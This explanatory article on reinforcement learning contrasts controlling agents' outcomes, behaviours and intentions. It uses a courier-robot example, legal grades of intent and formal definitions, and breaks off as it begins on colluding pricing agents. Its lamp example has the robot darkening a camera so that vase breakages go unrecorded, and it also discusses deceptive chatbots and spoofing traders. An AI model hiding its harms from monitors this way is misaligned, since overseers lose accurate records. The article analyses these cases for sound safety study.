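# Controlling the behaviours versus the outcomes of reinforcement learning agents

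## Reinforcement learning, and the three things a designer can try to control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts over time towards the actions that bring the highest total, without being shown the right action for each situation. Engineers use the method for games, robots, recommendation systems and the later stages of training language models. A designer can try to control the results the agent produces, the actions it takes to produce them, or the goals it acts for. A method that controls one of these may not control the others.

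### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building. It earns a reward of 10 for each delivery and loses 1 for every step. At the start of each trip, it chooses between two routes. The short route takes 3 steps, so a delivery earns 10 − 3 = 7, but it runs through a narrow corridor where the robot breaks a vase with probability 0.2. The long route takes 6 steps, so a delivery earns 10 − 6 = 4, and the robot breaks nothing. The reward does not depend on whether the vase breaks.

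The state is the situation as the agent finds it: here, the robot's position and whether the vase is whole. An action is one of the moves open to the robot in that state. After each action the world passes to a new state, often with an element of chance, and this passage is a transition. When the robot squeezes past the vase, for instance, the next state contains a broken vase with probability 0.2 and a whole one with probability 0.8. The reward is the number that arrives with each step. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard way of collecting these pieces into one object, the Markov decision process:

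$$M = (S, A, P, r, \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. A requirement such as "do not use the same door twice" refers to the past, so the agent can follow it only if the state records which doors it has used.

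The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one trip, for the courier), with later rewards possibly discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends and favours agents that reach their goals quickly. The second effect can be large. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the short route's return falls from 7 to 5.39 and the long route's from 4 to 1.22. Since the courier's trips always end, $\gamma$ can be 1 here, which leaves the returns at 7 and 4.

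A policy is the rule, learned in training, that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

A courier robot that chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin has a value of 5.5 at the start of a trip. One that always takes the short route has a value of 7, the highest of any policy. So if the learning algorithm works exactly as intended, the robot will learn to always take the short route and will break a vase on about one trip in five.

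Many researchers accept some form of the "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. On this view, the designer could in principle have put everything that matters into the reward. Murphy remarks that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. The courier's problem is more ordinary, because the designer simply left out the vase, which people in the office care about.

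### Learning with and without a model

To improve its policy, the agent needs some estimate of what each action is worth. Many algorithms store this as a table or a neural network $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, adjusts one entry after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

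The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the best estimate at the next state. Suppose the courier robot's estimate for the short route is 5, its best estimate one step into the corridor is 8, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The robot takes the step and loses 1. The newer estimate is −1 + 8 = 7, the gap is 2, and the old estimate rises from 5 to 6. Further trips move it towards 7, the true value.

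The update uses the next state only to look up another estimate. The agent keeps no record of where the step led or how likely it was to lead there. A broken vase doesn't change any of the numbers in the update, because the remaining steps earn the same reward either way. This kind of agent is called model-free because it learns from experience which actions earn reward, without learning or using an explicit model of what they lead to.

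A model-based agent uses predictions to choose its actions. In Murphy's account, it first learns the transition probabilities and the rewards, then computes a policy from them, for example by searching ahead through possible sequences of actions. Some agents are given the model instead, such as a Go program with the rules built in. A model-based courier would estimate that the step past the vase breaks it one time in five, and could consult that estimate before moving. With the same reward, this courier takes the short route too, but it has a prediction about the vase that a designer could use.

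Model-free learning is attractive because nobody has to build or learn a model of the environment. However, Ashton and Franklin (2025) point out in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that it works well only where experience is easy to gather. They add that the boundary between model-free and model-based learning is blurring, since many systems combine them.

"Model-free" describes how an agent learns, so an agent that was never given a model may still represent the consequences of its actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The researchers looked inside the network for concepts that a planner would need and traced how plans formed there. When they altered these internal representations, the agent's moves changed.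 The plans predicted long-term effects of the agent's actions, and they emerged in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation. The study covers one kind of agent in one puzzle, so it shows that planning can arise without an explicit model, but not how often it does.

### Training and deployment

During training the policy keeps changing. Once training ends, the designer usually freezes it, and from then on, as Ashton and Franklin describe it, the agent chooses an action by looking it up. (Some systems go on learning in use, and for them the line is less sharp.)

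The distinction matters because an agent in training has to try different actions. In a common scheme, the agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest but sometimes takes a random one. Suppose the courier has learned to prefer the long route, but on one trip in ten picks between the two routes at random. It then takes the short route on 5% of training trips and breaks a vase on about 1% of all training trips. In deployment, with the random choices switched off, it always takes the long route and breaks no vases.

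This hardly matters for vases in a simulator, but it can be the main difficulty for physical machines. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) criticises earlier methods that learned the risk of disaster from experience, because the learner had to go through repeated car collisions or helicopter crashes before it could estimate how likely they were. According to *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), existing safe methods mostly reduce or bound the risk from unsafe states, so the agent may still enter them while it learns. Under the widely used definition of safe reinforcement learning in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), constraints can apply during learning, deployment or both, and a designer has to decide which.

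### Outcomes, behaviour and intentions

An outcome is a state of the world that the agent's actions help to bring about, such as a parcel on the right desk or a vase in pieces. Behaviour is the agent's actions in given situations and their pattern over time, such as entering the narrow corridor or slowing down near people. An intention is the outcome that the agent chose an action to achieve. Any other outcome of the action is a side effect. The courier takes the short route to deliver sooner, and the broken vase is a side effect.

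Ashton and Franklin hold that whoever intends an end also intends the intermediate results necessary for reaching it. On their view, a recommender system built to maximise engagement might intend to change its users' preferences, if that is the only way to do so. Formal definitions of intention differ, and how well any of them fits a machine that only looks up its next action is debatable. Designers still have to consider the question, because some rules depend on intention. Ashton and Franklin give the example of competition law, which often prohibits conduct intended to drive a company's rivals out of business.

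Research on safe reinforcement learning began mostly with outcomes. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011), which first appeared in 2005, marks certain states as "error states", using the example of a chemical plant that may explode when its temperature or pressure passes some threshold. Geibel and Wysotzki defined the risk of a policy as the probability that it ends in an error state, and looked for the policy with the highest return among those whose risk stays under a chosen limit. They preferred this to the simpler remedy of a large negative reward for entering an error state, because with a penalty the designer does not know how large the remaining risk is, and because it seemed wrong to them to combine an explosion and the plant's yield in a single measure when lives are at stake. If a broken vase counts as an error state,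 the courier's short route has a risk of 0.2 and the long route a risk of 0. The robot may move in any way that keeps the probability of breaking the vase under the limit.

Later work put limits on the agent's choice of actions. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) considers cases such as a parent who does not want a film service to recommend certain films to a child, even if the child would enjoy them. A doctor may also want a system not to suggest a drug that typically works, out of concern for the patient's quality of life. Such constraints are independent of the reward. The agent first learns them from a teacher, who tells it whether each choice was acceptable, and then acts without the teacher. A parameter sets the balance between constraints and reward, from 0 (only the learned constraints) to 1 (only the reward).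 At any setting above 0, the reward can lead the agent away from the constraints, so the method gives a weaker guarantee than a ban.

Ashton and Franklin cite this work as a sign that the field had widened from keeping agents out of certain states to restricting behaviour as well. Current definitions cover both. Kushwaha and colleagues describe safety requirements as constraints on the agent's behaviour or on outcomes in its environment. Their examples include a limit on the torque a robot arm may apply at any step, which constrains behaviour, and a minimum distance that a self-driving car must keep from others, which constrains an outcome. Intentions have had less attention. The safety chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers topics from cost budgets to components that block unsafe actions, but none of its headings concerns what the agent is aiming at.

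For the courier, the three kinds of control come to different demands, and the two routes fare differently under each.

| Kind of control | What it asks of the courier | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Leave the vase whole | Fails on one trip in five | Passes |
| Behaviour | Stay out of the narrow corridor | Fails on every trip | Passes |
| Intention | Do not break the vase as an end or as a means | Passes | Passes |

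The short route passes the test of intention because breaking the vase does not help the robot deliver the parcel. A rule against intentional breakage would therefore not protect any of the vases in this building. If the vase blocked the corridor and the robot could get through only by knocking it down, the breakage would be a means to the delivery, at least on Ashton and Franklin's view, and the short route would fail the test.

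The rule about the corridor is the easiest to check, since an observer only needs to see where the robot goes. But the rule takes no account of where the vase is. It still lowers the return by 3 points per trip after someone has moved the vase to a cupboard, and it doesn't protect the vase if someone moves it to the long route. Requiring that the vase stay intact matches what the office cares about wherever the vase stands, but somebody still has to decide whether the robot must never break it or may break it at most once in a given number of trips. The robot also needs a way to learn which of its actions put the vase in danger.

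A designer facing a requirement like these has six tasks. The first is to classify it as a matter of outcome, behaviour or intention, since the same sentence ("don't break the vase") can be any of the three. The second is to choose the agent, because a model-free courier makes no explicit prediction about the vase that an instruction could refer to. The third is to specify the task by writing the reward. The fourth is to constrain the agent where the reward is the wrong tool, with a limit on expected cost or a shield that blocks unsafe actions. The fifth is to train the agent, and the earlier interventions can alter what it learns. The sixth is to test the trained agent in new situations, which may reveal a policy that only happened to suit the training building.

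## Deciding whether a requirement is about an outcome, a behaviour or an intention

People who state a requirement rarely say which kind it is, so the designer has to work it out. The designer can first imagine two agents that do the same things with the same results, but for different purposes. If one could break the requirement while the other meets it, the requirement is about an intention. If not, the designer can imagine two agents that reach the same result by different actions. If one could break the requirement while the other meets it, the requirement is about behaviour. If only the result matters, the requirement is about an outcome.

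"No collisions" is a rule about an outcome. A self-driving car that hits a lamp post has collided with it, whether it swerved or failed to brake. "Never enter this lane" is a rule about behaviour. Suppose two cars end up in a closed lane, one because it steered there and the other because a lorry pushed it. Only the first car entered the lane in the sense the rule has in mind. (If the lane has to stay empty for ambulances, the designer probably wants an outcome rule instead, and then both cars are violations.)

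"Do not deceive" is a rule about intention. Suppose two sales chatbots give customers the same wrong delivery date, one because its timetable is outdated and the other because it has learned that early dates increase sales. Both make the same false statement and cause the same false belief, but only the second deceives customers. A ban on making false statements (a behaviour) or causing false beliefs (an outcome) would also prohibit the first chatbot's honest mistake.

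In *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, Ashton (2021) sorted the laws an agent might have to obey into six types and asked what a program would need in order to check each one. The table lists these types alongside the three kinds of control.

| Type of rule | Example | Concerns | Needed to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state must not occur | No drones near the airport | Outcome | The current state |
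| The agent must not cause a state | No creating a disorderly market | Outcome | A causal model that separates the agent's effects from other people's |
| A sequence of actions | No careless driving | Behaviour | A record of past actions |
| A sequence of actions that causes a state | No causing death by careless driving | Behaviour and outcome | The record, and perhaps a causal model |
| Steps towards a harm that may never happen | No attempted murder | Behaviour and usually intention | Predictions of what the steps would lead to |
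| Actions done for a forbidden purpose | No placing orders with the intent to cancel them | Intention | All of the above, and possibly the agent's rewards or values |

Whether a requirement is about an outcome or a behaviour can depend on how the designer defines the states. Ashton points out that a designer can turn a rule about actions into a rule about states by adding a variable that records whether the forbidden sequence has occurred, as with the earlier rule against using the same door twice. This takes much more computation when there are many rules, because each new variable enlarges the set of states. It does not help with intentions, because somebody still has to decide when a program should set a variable such as "was trying to deceive" to true.

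### Rules that depend on purpose

Ensuring that an agent cannot do any harm is enough for a requirement such as avoiding collisions, whatever the agent's purpose, but not for offences in which the purpose is what makes the conduct wrong.

The ban on spoofing, a way of manipulating a financial market, is a requirement about intention. A trader places large buy orders, and the price rises because other traders see the apparent demand. The trader then profits from the rise and cancels the orders. United States law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. Honest traders also cancel orders, often because the price has moved, so two traders can leave identical records when only one of them is spoofing. A ban on cancelling would stop honest traders from withdrawing their orders too. An agent's cancellation rate isn't enough to show whether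 it is spoofing, since an honest agent may cancel often, and an agent that spoofs only under particular conditions could have an average rate.

The competition offences mentioned earlier are similar. In Australia, predatory pricing involves a purpose such as eliminating or substantially damaging a competitor. Suppose two shops cut a price to the same level, one to clear old stock and the other to bankrupt a rival across the road. The rival may close in either case. A rule against causing a rival to close would outlaw successful competition.

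Under the United Kingdom's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud if they dishonestly make a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intend to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or the risk of one. No one has to lose money. A rule against customer losses would therefore not cover a fraud that failed, but it would cover an honest investment that went badly.

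Lawmakers define some offences by intention so that ordinary price cuts and honest errors stay legal. This works only if people can tell what the actor intended. Without a definition of intention that applies to software, a bank can't check whether its trading agent is spoofing before deploying it, and a regulator can't prove it afterwards. Firms would then have a reason to use algorithms for trading that could get a human prosecuted.

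### The legal grades of intent

English courts have avoided giving juries an exact definition of intention. Ashton drew four definitions of intention for algorithms from the case law and legal scholarship, each covering a different relation between an action and its result.

Direct intent is the highest grade of intent. In Ashton's account, an agent directly intends a state if its action foreseeably causes the state, it aims at or desires the state, and it had an alternative. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from a great distance intends to kill, even if the shot will probably miss. Where it is unclear what a program desires, Ashton suggests asking instead whether the agent would have acted differently if the action could not have produced the result.

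Means-end intent covers the intermediate results that an agent must bring about to reach its goal. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because he meant to expose corruption by doing so. Lawyers treat means-end intent as equal to direct intent.

Oblique intent covers side effects that are almost certain. The standard example is a plane owner who puts a bomb on the plane to collect the insurance. The owner has no wish to kill the passengers but knows that they will die if the bomb explodes. English juries may find that such a defendant intended the deaths if death was a virtual certainty and the defendant realised this. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, wrote this as a pair of conditions. Suppose an agent takes action $a$ to bring about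 an intended outcome $\hat{o}$. It obliquely intends a side effect $o^*$ if either of these holds:

$$P(o^* \mid a) > C \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(o^* \mid a, \hat{o}) > C$$

The threshold $C$ would have to be close to 1 to match "virtual certainty". The second condition covers plans that will probably fail. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will probably live, so the first condition does not hold. But if the owner collects the insurance, the passengers have certainly died, so the second condition holds. Neither condition requires knowing how much the agent values the side effect, so oblique intent is easier to check than direct intent.

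An agent has ulterior intent if it is committed to acting in a certain way when some situation arises, and would then act with direct or oblique intent. This matters for trained agents because a frozen policy already fixes what the agent will do in every situation. A trading agent whose policy is to spoof only on quiet days has ulterior intent from the day its owner deploys it, even if no quiet day has come yet.

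Recklessness and negligence rank below these four grades. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while negligence covers risks that the actor should have noticed but didn't.

The philosopher Duff (1990), in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, gives a test for separating intended effects from side effects. An action has at least partly failed if an intended effect does not happen, but it is no less successful if a side effect does not happen. Duff applies this to Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape and killed twelve people living nearby. The plan would have failed if the wall had stayed up, but it would have gone just as well if nobody had died, so Barrett did not intend the deaths.

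Duff does not think this excuses Barrett. In his view, people can bring about an effect intentionally without acting in order to bring it about. If Barrett was certain that the bomb would kill, he was fully responsible for the deaths, because they were a strong reason against planting it and he went ahead anyway. By contrast, Duff thinks it would be odd to say that someone who leaves footprints while crossing a snowy lawn marked the snow intentionally, unless there was a reason to keep it smooth. A designer therefore has to decide whether a rule covers only what the agent aims at or also the harm it accepts in pursuing that aim.

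### Comparing the action with an alternative

To apply Duff's test, we consider what would follow if the effect did not happen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, instead consider what the agent would do if the effect were going to happen regardless of its action.

Ashton applies their definition to the plane owner, who can either plant the bomb or go shopping. The insurance is worth 100 to the owner and the shopping trip 1. Ashton specifies only that the value of the passengers' deaths is negative, so suppose it is −10. Planting the bomb is then worth 90. If the insurance were certain to pay out anyway, going shopping would be worth 101, and the owner would have no reason to plant the bomb. So the payout was a reason for planting it. If the deaths were certain to happen anyway, but not the payout, shopping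 would be worth −9. The owner would still prefer to plant the bomb, so the deaths were not a reason for planting it.

Testing one outcome at a time can miss what an agent intends. Suppose the owner holds two policies worth 100 each, which makes the bomb worth 190. Guaranteeing one payout raises the value of shopping only to 101, so neither payout seems to be intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of variables that together would make the alternative at least as good. An agent intends to influence every variable in such a set, which here contains both payouts.

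Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add two conditions for an agent to intend a particular outcome, and not just to intend to affect a variable. The outcome must be possible given the action, and no other possible value of the variable may be better for the agent. Ashton notes that the second condition is extreme, since people often act for a result that is merely good enough, and that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit this.

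*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) shows that the condition can also give the wrong answer. Its example is a recommender system that gains when a user keeps watching. Suppose the system gets 3 if the user falls asleep with the app running, 1 if the user watches as usual and 0 if the user leaves. It cannot influence whether the user falls asleep, but it chooses addictive videos to keep the user watching. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, however, the system intends the user to fall asleep, because that is the best possible value of a variable it is trying to influence. It does not intend the ordinary watching, even though it chose the videos for that purpose.

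Ward and colleagues keep the idea of a guaranteed outcome but don't require that outcome to be the best. They build their definition in three steps.

Under the first version of the definition, an agent intended an outcome if a different action would have served it just as well, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition also covers means. A coffee-fetching robot intends to acquire the beans, because it could skip that step if it were certain to have them.

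The second version covers actions taken for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she could keep her money and still have one of the benefits, she would have only 4, so she would still give. With two of them, she would have 8 and would not give. Any two benefits therefore form a smallest set sufficient to change her decision. Every benefit belongs to such a set, so she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, which is worth nothing to her and so never belongs to a smallest set, which makes it a side effect.

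The third version deals with chance. A spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal gets lost, and a submarine that picks its course at random runs into the mines anyway. The spy wanted this to happen but did not cause it. Ward and colleagues fix the outcome only in certain settings, and they also require the set of settings to be as small as possible. A setting is one way that all the chance events could turn out. The smallest set excludes settings in which the outcome would have happened whatever the agent did. This also corrects the recommender example, because the system now counts as intending the ordinary watching but not the sleeping.

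The full condition compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with another policy $\hat{\pi}$ that it could have followed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the other policy if, in the settings listed in $W$, the variables in the set $Y$ took the values they have under $\pi$. The agent intends those values in those settings if the inequality holds and would fail for any smaller $Y$ or $W$.

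Both sides use the agent's own beliefs about the world. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. The next section covers whether a model-free agent, which makes no explicit predictions, has the right kind of beliefs.

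### The courier and the lamp

Suppose the office installs a camera that records breakages and charges the courier robot 20 for each recorded one. There is a lamp in the narrow corridor, and the camera sees nothing there without it. The robot can switch the lamp off, which takes one step. It now has three options:

| Option | Calculation | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, lamp on | 10 − 3 − (0.2 × 20) | 3 |
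| Long route | 10 − 6 | 4 |
| Short route, lamp off | 10 − 4 | 6 |

The best policy is to switch off the lamp and take the short route. The robot still breaks the vase on one trip in five, but the camera no longer records it.

We can test whether the robot intends the missing record by comparing its policy with taking the short route and leaving the lamp on, which is worth 3. If the camera were certain to record nothing anyway, this alternative would be worth 10 − 3 = 7. This is more than 6, so the robot would have no reason to touch the lamp. The robot therefore intends the missing record, but only on the trips when the vase breaks, since on the others there would be nothing to record.

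The robot also intends the darkness, as a means, because if the corridor were sure to be dark already, it could skip the switch and earn 7.

Unlike the missing record, the breakage gives the robot no reason for what it does. Suppose the vase were certain to break on the same trips whichever option the robot took. The short route with the lamp on would still be worth 3, and the long route would be worth 4 if the camera missed the breakage and 0 if it recorded it. All of these values are below 6. The breakage can't be added to the missing record either, because the definition requires the smallest sufficient set and the missing record is enough by itself.

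Duff's test gives the same result. If the vase survives, the trip earns 6, the same as when the vase breaks in the dark. If someone turns the lamp back on and the camera records a breakage, the trip earns 10 − 4 − 20 = −14, and the plan has failed.

Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which alternatives the designer includes. All three options deliver the parcel, so guaranteeing delivery would change nothing and delivery does not count as intended. If the designer also includes staying at the desk, worth 0, the robot intends the delivery by the basic test, because staying would be worth 10 if the parcel were certain to arrive anyway. Designers who use this definition should therefore include doing nothing among the alternatives.

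This robot would violate a rule against intentionally hiding breakages, but not one against intentionally breaking vases. The breakage is not obliquely intended either, because it is far from virtually certain. Its probability is 0.2 given what the robot does, and still 0.2 given that the camera records nothing.

A court might still call the robot's behaviour reckless. One chance in five is a substantial risk, and the robot takes it to save two steps over the long route. Whether the risk is unjustifiable depends on what the vase is worth and how urgent the parcel is. "Do not break things recklessly" is therefore a stricter rule than "do not break things intentionally". It is also harder to write down, because the designer has to rank the possible harms and say how much risk of each is acceptable.

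### Whether a machine can intend anything

Many researchers are reluctant to say that software intends anything. Shanahan, cited by Ward and colleagues, warns against words such as "believes" and "intends" because they encourage people to think of AI systems as human. The lawyers Ayres and Balkin describe AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer's states have at most a meaning borrowed from the people who designed it.

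The formal definitions avoid some of this dispute, since the courier calculation doesn't require the robot to be conscious. But they may attribute intentions to too many systems. Ward and colleagues also give a version that depends only on whether a system changes its behaviour when someone fixes an outcome, and they acknowledge that it may apply to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat that stops heating once a fire has warmed the room might qualify. They answer that the label becomes more appropriate the better one can model the system as a rational agent, which makes intention a matter of degree. They also say it is unclear how far systems such as language models meet the definition's assumptions.

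Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that lawyers do not need to determine what goes on inside the machine. They see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, one that courts have never needed direct access to anyone's mind to use. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), an American court held a man to the sale of his farm, although he said he had signed as a joke, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew and intended.

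For AI systems, Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors:

- how much the system acts on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles, which they also tested in experiments;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how opaque it is;
- how risky the setting is in which someone has deployed it.

The first two factors are evidence about what the system is doing, while the other three are mainly reasons to hold somebody responsible for it. A court could therefore treat an opaque chatbot's conduct towards children as intentional even if the harm did not count as intended under Ward and colleagues' test. Gervais and Nay accept that the same system might count as acting intentionally in a civil claim and not in a criminal case. A standard that varies in this way may suit a court looking back at an injury, but it is less useful to a designer,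 who needs to know before deployment which outcomes the agent is acting for. Comparing returns at least gives an answer that other people can check.

The disagreement matters most for offences such as spoofing. Sceptics can deal with most accidents by holding the people behind the machine to a standard of reasonable care. But if a trading agent cannot intend to cancel its orders, and no human at the bank intended to cancel them either, nobody has spoofed under the present definition. Lawmakers would have to rewrite the offence, or courts would have to attribute an intention to the agent, as Gervais and Nay would allow for some purposes.

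They would not then punish the robot, because it is not a legal person. If anyone was reckless about the vase, it was the company that deployed the courier. Under the approach Gervais and Nay favour, a court would ask what the company knew about the risk when it deployed the robot, and whether it went ahead without adequate safeguards. Pointing to the camera's empty records might not be a defence, because courts can treat a deliberate refusal to find out as equivalent to knowledge. Repeated breakages in a dark corridor would give a manager good reason to check the lamp.

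## What a model-free agent can and cannot be told

Ward and colleagues define intention by what an agent believes its actions will lead to. A model-free agent such as the Q-learning courier makes no explicit predictions, but Ashton and Franklin argue that it can still intend outcomes if we judge it together with the environment it learned in. They also argue that it cannot predict or explain those outcomes, which makes it hard to give the agent an instruction such as "do not lie".

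### Intending without predicting

Under Duff's basic definition, a person acts with the intention of producing a result if they want the result, believe that the action might produce it, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin look for each of these conditions in a model-free agent. The reward takes the place of wanting, and experience in training takes the place of belief. The learning rule makes the agent more likely to choose actions that tend to produce the rewarded result, and the finished policy keeps that preference. The courier robot takes the short route because that route led to deliveries in training.

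The same reasoning applies to actions that are means to an end. Q-learning passes value backwards from each state to the one before it, so a step that earns nothing still gains value if deliveries tend to follow. Ashton argued earlier, in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), that model-free methods plan implicitly in this way. A courier that could only get through the corridor by knocking down the vase would learn to assign a high value to knocking it down, but would have no record of why.

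Ashton and Franklin admit that they may be "stretching belief too far", since an agent without a model does not know whether the result is possible from its present state. Their alternative is Duff's test of failure. Many agents store the return they expect, so we can check which results would fall short of it. The courier expects to earn 7 on the short route, and it earns −3 if it drops the parcel but still earns 7 if it breaks the vase, so only dropping the parcel counts as a failure under this test.

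This works better for goals than for side effects. The courier's table contains something like a belief that the short route leads to high reward, but it would contain nothing about the vase even if the vase broke on every trip. Oblique intent requires the actor to realise that the harm is virtually certain, and nothing in the table could count as realising it. The simulator in which the robot trained contains the breakages, which is one reason to judge the agent and its training environment together. However, the developer holds the simulator, so it is better evidence of what the developer could have known than of what the robot knew.

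### The comparison with human habits

Ashton and Franklin compare model-free agents to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. An experienced driver brakes at a red light without working out what would happen if they didn't, and a trained agent looks up its next action in a similar way. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson accept that people can act intentionally without deliberating first, so the agent's lack of deliberation does not rule out intention.

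The law offers some support for this. People who were unaware of what they were doing, for example because they were asleep, can plead automatism and escape conviction. Ashton and Franklin think fast thinking is closer to provocation, a momentary loss of control, which only reduces blame, and only for certain crimes.

But the comparison has a gap. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser's account of habit, which requires a conscious intention either when the person acts or at some point in the past. The driver once learned why to brake at red lights and can still explain it. The agent, which acts from a table of values, has never had a conscious intention and has no slower system that could interrupt its habits. Psychologists also dispute whether people have two separate systems, and Ashton and Franklin warn that the analogy gives an AI design no scientific support. Their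 case has to rest on the agent's reward and training history.

### Why "do not lie" is hard to pass on

Suppose the sales chatbot that learned that early delivery dates increase sales is a Q-learner choosing among stock messages. Ashton and Franklin cite an everyday understanding in which deception involves a false statement, knowledge that it is false and an intent that the listener should believe it. The chatbot's table gives a value for each message in each state, but it has no entry for the true delivery date or for what the customer believes, so "do not lie" does not single out any of its actions. The designer could deduct points for every wrong date, given a checker that has the right ones, but this would turn the requirement into a rule about behaviour.

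A plain Q-learner lacks both a model and an input through which anyone could give it an instruction. An agent trained to take a goal as an extra input may be able to follow a new instruction, such as "reach the desk without entering the corridor", even without an explicit model. But "do not intend to deceive" doesn't describe states or actions as these goals do, so somebody would still have to work out what the agent is choosing its messages to achieve.

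### What the values leave out

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proved that a trained agent's values are not enough, in general, to work out which outcomes it expects. In their example, an agent is at a fork with an upper and a lower branch. Each branch ends in a choice between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1, and there are no other rewards. The best path through either branch earns 2, so the agent's value at the fork is 2 whichever branch it expects to take. The theorem covers any problem with more than one optimal policy.

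The courier shows a related loss of information, although it has only one best route. We can split the value of the short route into deliveries with the vase whole and deliveries with it broken:

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 10 - 3 = 7$$

If the vase broke nine times in ten, the sum would still be 7, so nobody can recover the probability of a breakage from it.

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to keep a second record during training, which they call a belief map. For each state and action, the map $H(s,a)$ estimates how often the agent will go on to visit every other state and take every other action. The agent updates it alongside the Q-values:

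$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,1_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,\right]$$

The term $1_{s,a}$ counts one visit to the current state and action, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the Q-learning rule with visits in place of rewards.

Suppose the courier is about to pass the vase, the map's estimate for "delivers with the vase broken" is 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the vase breaks, the matching estimate at the next state is 1, so the current estimate rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28. If the vase survives, the current estimate falls to 0.2 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.18. The vase breaks on one pass in five, so the estimate stays close to 0.2 on average. The map doesn't change the courier's choices, but it lets a designer look up what usually follows them.

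If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards gives exactly the Q-value after every update. Neural networks start from random values, so this guarantee does not hold for them, but Yau and colleagues still found their maps informative. They tested the method on blackjack, balancing a pole on a cart, and a taxi problem. One blackjack agent, trained on a small fixed set of past experience, stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated the risk of going over 21. Simulating its games would not have revealed this, because a simulation shows what will happen rather than what the agent learned to expect.

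The method suits problems with few states, and the designer has to include the vase in the state before training starts. Yau and colleagues also call everything the agent expects an "intended outcome", so the courier's map would list the broken vase alongside the delivered parcel. Separating the goal from the side effect would require a further test, such as the one from Ward and colleagues.

### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

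Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The basic version had two firms. Each program saw both prices from the previous round, chose one of 15 prices and received its profit as the reward. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and the programs usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle.

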